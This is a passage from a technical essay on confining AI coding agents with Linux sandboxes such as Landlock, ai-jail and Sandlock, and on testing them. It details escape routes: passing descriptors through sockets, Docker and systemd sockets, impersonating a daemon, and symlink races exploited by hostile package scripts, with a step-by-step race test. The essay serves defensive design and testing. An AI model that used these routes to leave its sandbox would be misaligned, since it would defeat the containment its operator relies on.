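These rules cover what the command does itself. The command can also gain access to a file that another process opens, and even a perfect check of the command's own `openat` calls would not prevent this.

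A process outside the sandbox can pass the command an open descriptor through a local socket. Landlock can limit which outside sockets the command connects to, but its scope flags restrict only outgoing communication, according to Linux kernel documentation. An outside program could still connect to a socket that the command has created in `/work` and pass a descriptor through it, but only if that program cooperates or makes a mistake.

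Landlock also offers some protection when a confined program passes a file descriptor to an unconfined one. If the confined program may write to the file but not truncate it, that limit stays attached to the descriptor. Salaün (2025) explains in *Landlock LSM* that this prevents a confused deputy attack, in which a program gets a more privileged one to misuse its rights. The limit does not help if the privileged program opens the file itself.

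Helper daemons, which are background services that act on requests, do exactly that. ai-jail's documentation gives two examples:

- **Docker:** The Docker daemon runs as root, so a container started through its socket can get around hidden directories, masks and Landlock.
- **systemd:** The user's service manager starts programs on request. A command that can contact it can have a program started outside the sandbox.

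ai-jail exposes both only if the user asks. But to let programs open windows, its default mode mounts a directory that can contain other services' sockets.

Garfinkel describes an older case, the name service cache daemon, which looks up entries in the system's user database for other programs. Access to its socket may reveal information that the policy was meant to hide. If the command can also create sockets in the socket's directory, it can impersonate the daemon and give other programs false entries. He also mentions core dumps, the memory images that the kernel writes when a program crashes. A program that cannot open any file can still create one this way. ai-jail prevents this by setting the core dump size limit to zero.

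Some helpers need no socket. A backup script may follow a symbolic link that the agent left in `/work`, an editor may run a project's build tasks when Alice opens the folder, and Alice's own Git may run a hook.

A launcher should therefore start with no outside sockets and add only those the command needs. A mount namespace can hide sockets that have a path, and a separate network namespace hides abstract ones. Before adding a socket, Alice has to consider everything the service behind it will do on request. If she adds Docker's socket, none of the five rules holds. Landlock's limit on sockets with a path doesn't affect tests that start their own database, because it applies only to servers outside the sandbox.

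### Do races matter if the agent is not hostile?

An accidental argument race is very unlikely. One thread would have to overwrite a path while another was using it, and a program with that bug would open the wrong files even without a sandbox.

Package managers replace links as part of their normal work, so they can cause semantic races by accident, but only when a replacement falls between a check and the file open that follows it. Suppose a build takes a minute, replaces one link at a random moment, and opens 1,000 files through that link. If each check leaves a gap of 50 microseconds before the open, the gaps total 50 milliseconds, and the replacement falls into one of them in about one build out of 1,200. Even then, the race does harm only if the policy treats the link's old and new destinations differently. Alice is far more likely to lose files because the agent deletes the wrong directory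 inside `/work`, which her policy permits.

On these assumptions, however, a team that runs 200 builds a day would hit a gap about once a week. Sakkinen recommends a disposable container for a similar reason. He expects ordinary carelessness to damage the system if the agent runs for long enough.

The stronger reply is that the model does not write all the code its commands run. `npm install` can run scripts from hundreds of packages, and one of their authors may be hostile even if the agent is not. Wang and Zheng therefore assume that the confined process may run code influenced by an attacker, including package scripts and commands the model generated after reading hostile text. Such code can trigger the race deliberately by swapping a link thousands of times a minute until it succeeds.

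Agents also run several tools at once, sometimes through subagents that work in the same directory. This makes accidental collisions more frequent and can let hostile code in one tool interfere with a file operation in another.

Alice can enforce most of her policy without settling how hostile the code may be, because mounts and Landlock prevent the races with little extra work. How hostile the code may be matters more where a supervisor has to read paths or addresses. If Alice only wants protection from mistakes, she might accept a supervisor that sends continue responses, but she should not describe it as protection against a malicious package.

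### What can a test show?

The simplest test is to attempt each forbidden operation and check that it fails. Six of Wang and Zheng's ten checks of Sandlock were of this kind. The tests should also cover less obvious ways to do the same thing. For example, a program can empty a file by opening it with `O_RDONLY | O_TRUNC`, and Salaün notes that this does not require Landlock's right to write. The tester should examine the files from outside the sandbox afterwards, because the monitor's log may be wrong.

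A test also has to cover permitted work, as Sandlock's other four checks did, and what programs do when the sandbox refuses a call. Garfinkel found several FreeBSD services that tried to drop their privileges, ignored the failure, and kept running with those privileges. A sandbox that refused the call to drop privileges would have made those services more dangerous.

Test results apply only to the configuration tested. On a kernel without Landlock, ai-jail runs without that layer, so a successful test on a developer's new laptop is weak evidence about an old server. The Linux man page *landlock(7)* recommends checking the Landlock version instead of the kernel version, because distributions sometimes add newer features to older kernels. The kernel can also report which known Landlock bugs it has fixed. Salaün advises most applications not to check this, since they might turn Landlock off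 and lose more protection than the bug would have removed, but a tester can usefully record it.

A test for a race can have one thread request a permitted file repeatedly while another keeps changing the path. A single success proves that the race exists. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 100,000 failures, this limit is 0.003 percent, which would still give an attacker an average of 30 successes in a million attempts. The limit does not apply if the attacker has better timing than the test, as may happen on a machine with a different number of processor cores.

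A tester who can modify the supervisor can get a clearer answer by making it pause between the check and the reply:

1. The target asks to open `/work/a`.
2. The supervisor approves the path and pauses.
3. Another thread changes the path to `/work/.git/hooks/pre-commit`, or another process replaces `/work/a` with a link to that file.
4. The supervisor replies, and the tester checks which file the target has received.

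If the target receives the hook, the gap exists, even if it is normally short. If the supervisor opened the file itself before pausing, the target always receives `/work/a`.

This only tests for a gap that someone already suspects. Janus's confusion of TCP and UDP sockets went unnoticed for years because nobody had thought to try `dup2`, even though triggering it needed no unlucky timing. Tests can prove that a sandbox breaks a rule, but however many pass, a bad sequence of events may still be possible. Ruling out a race requires showing from the code that the kernel always uses the same copy of the path, or the same file, that the sandbox checked.
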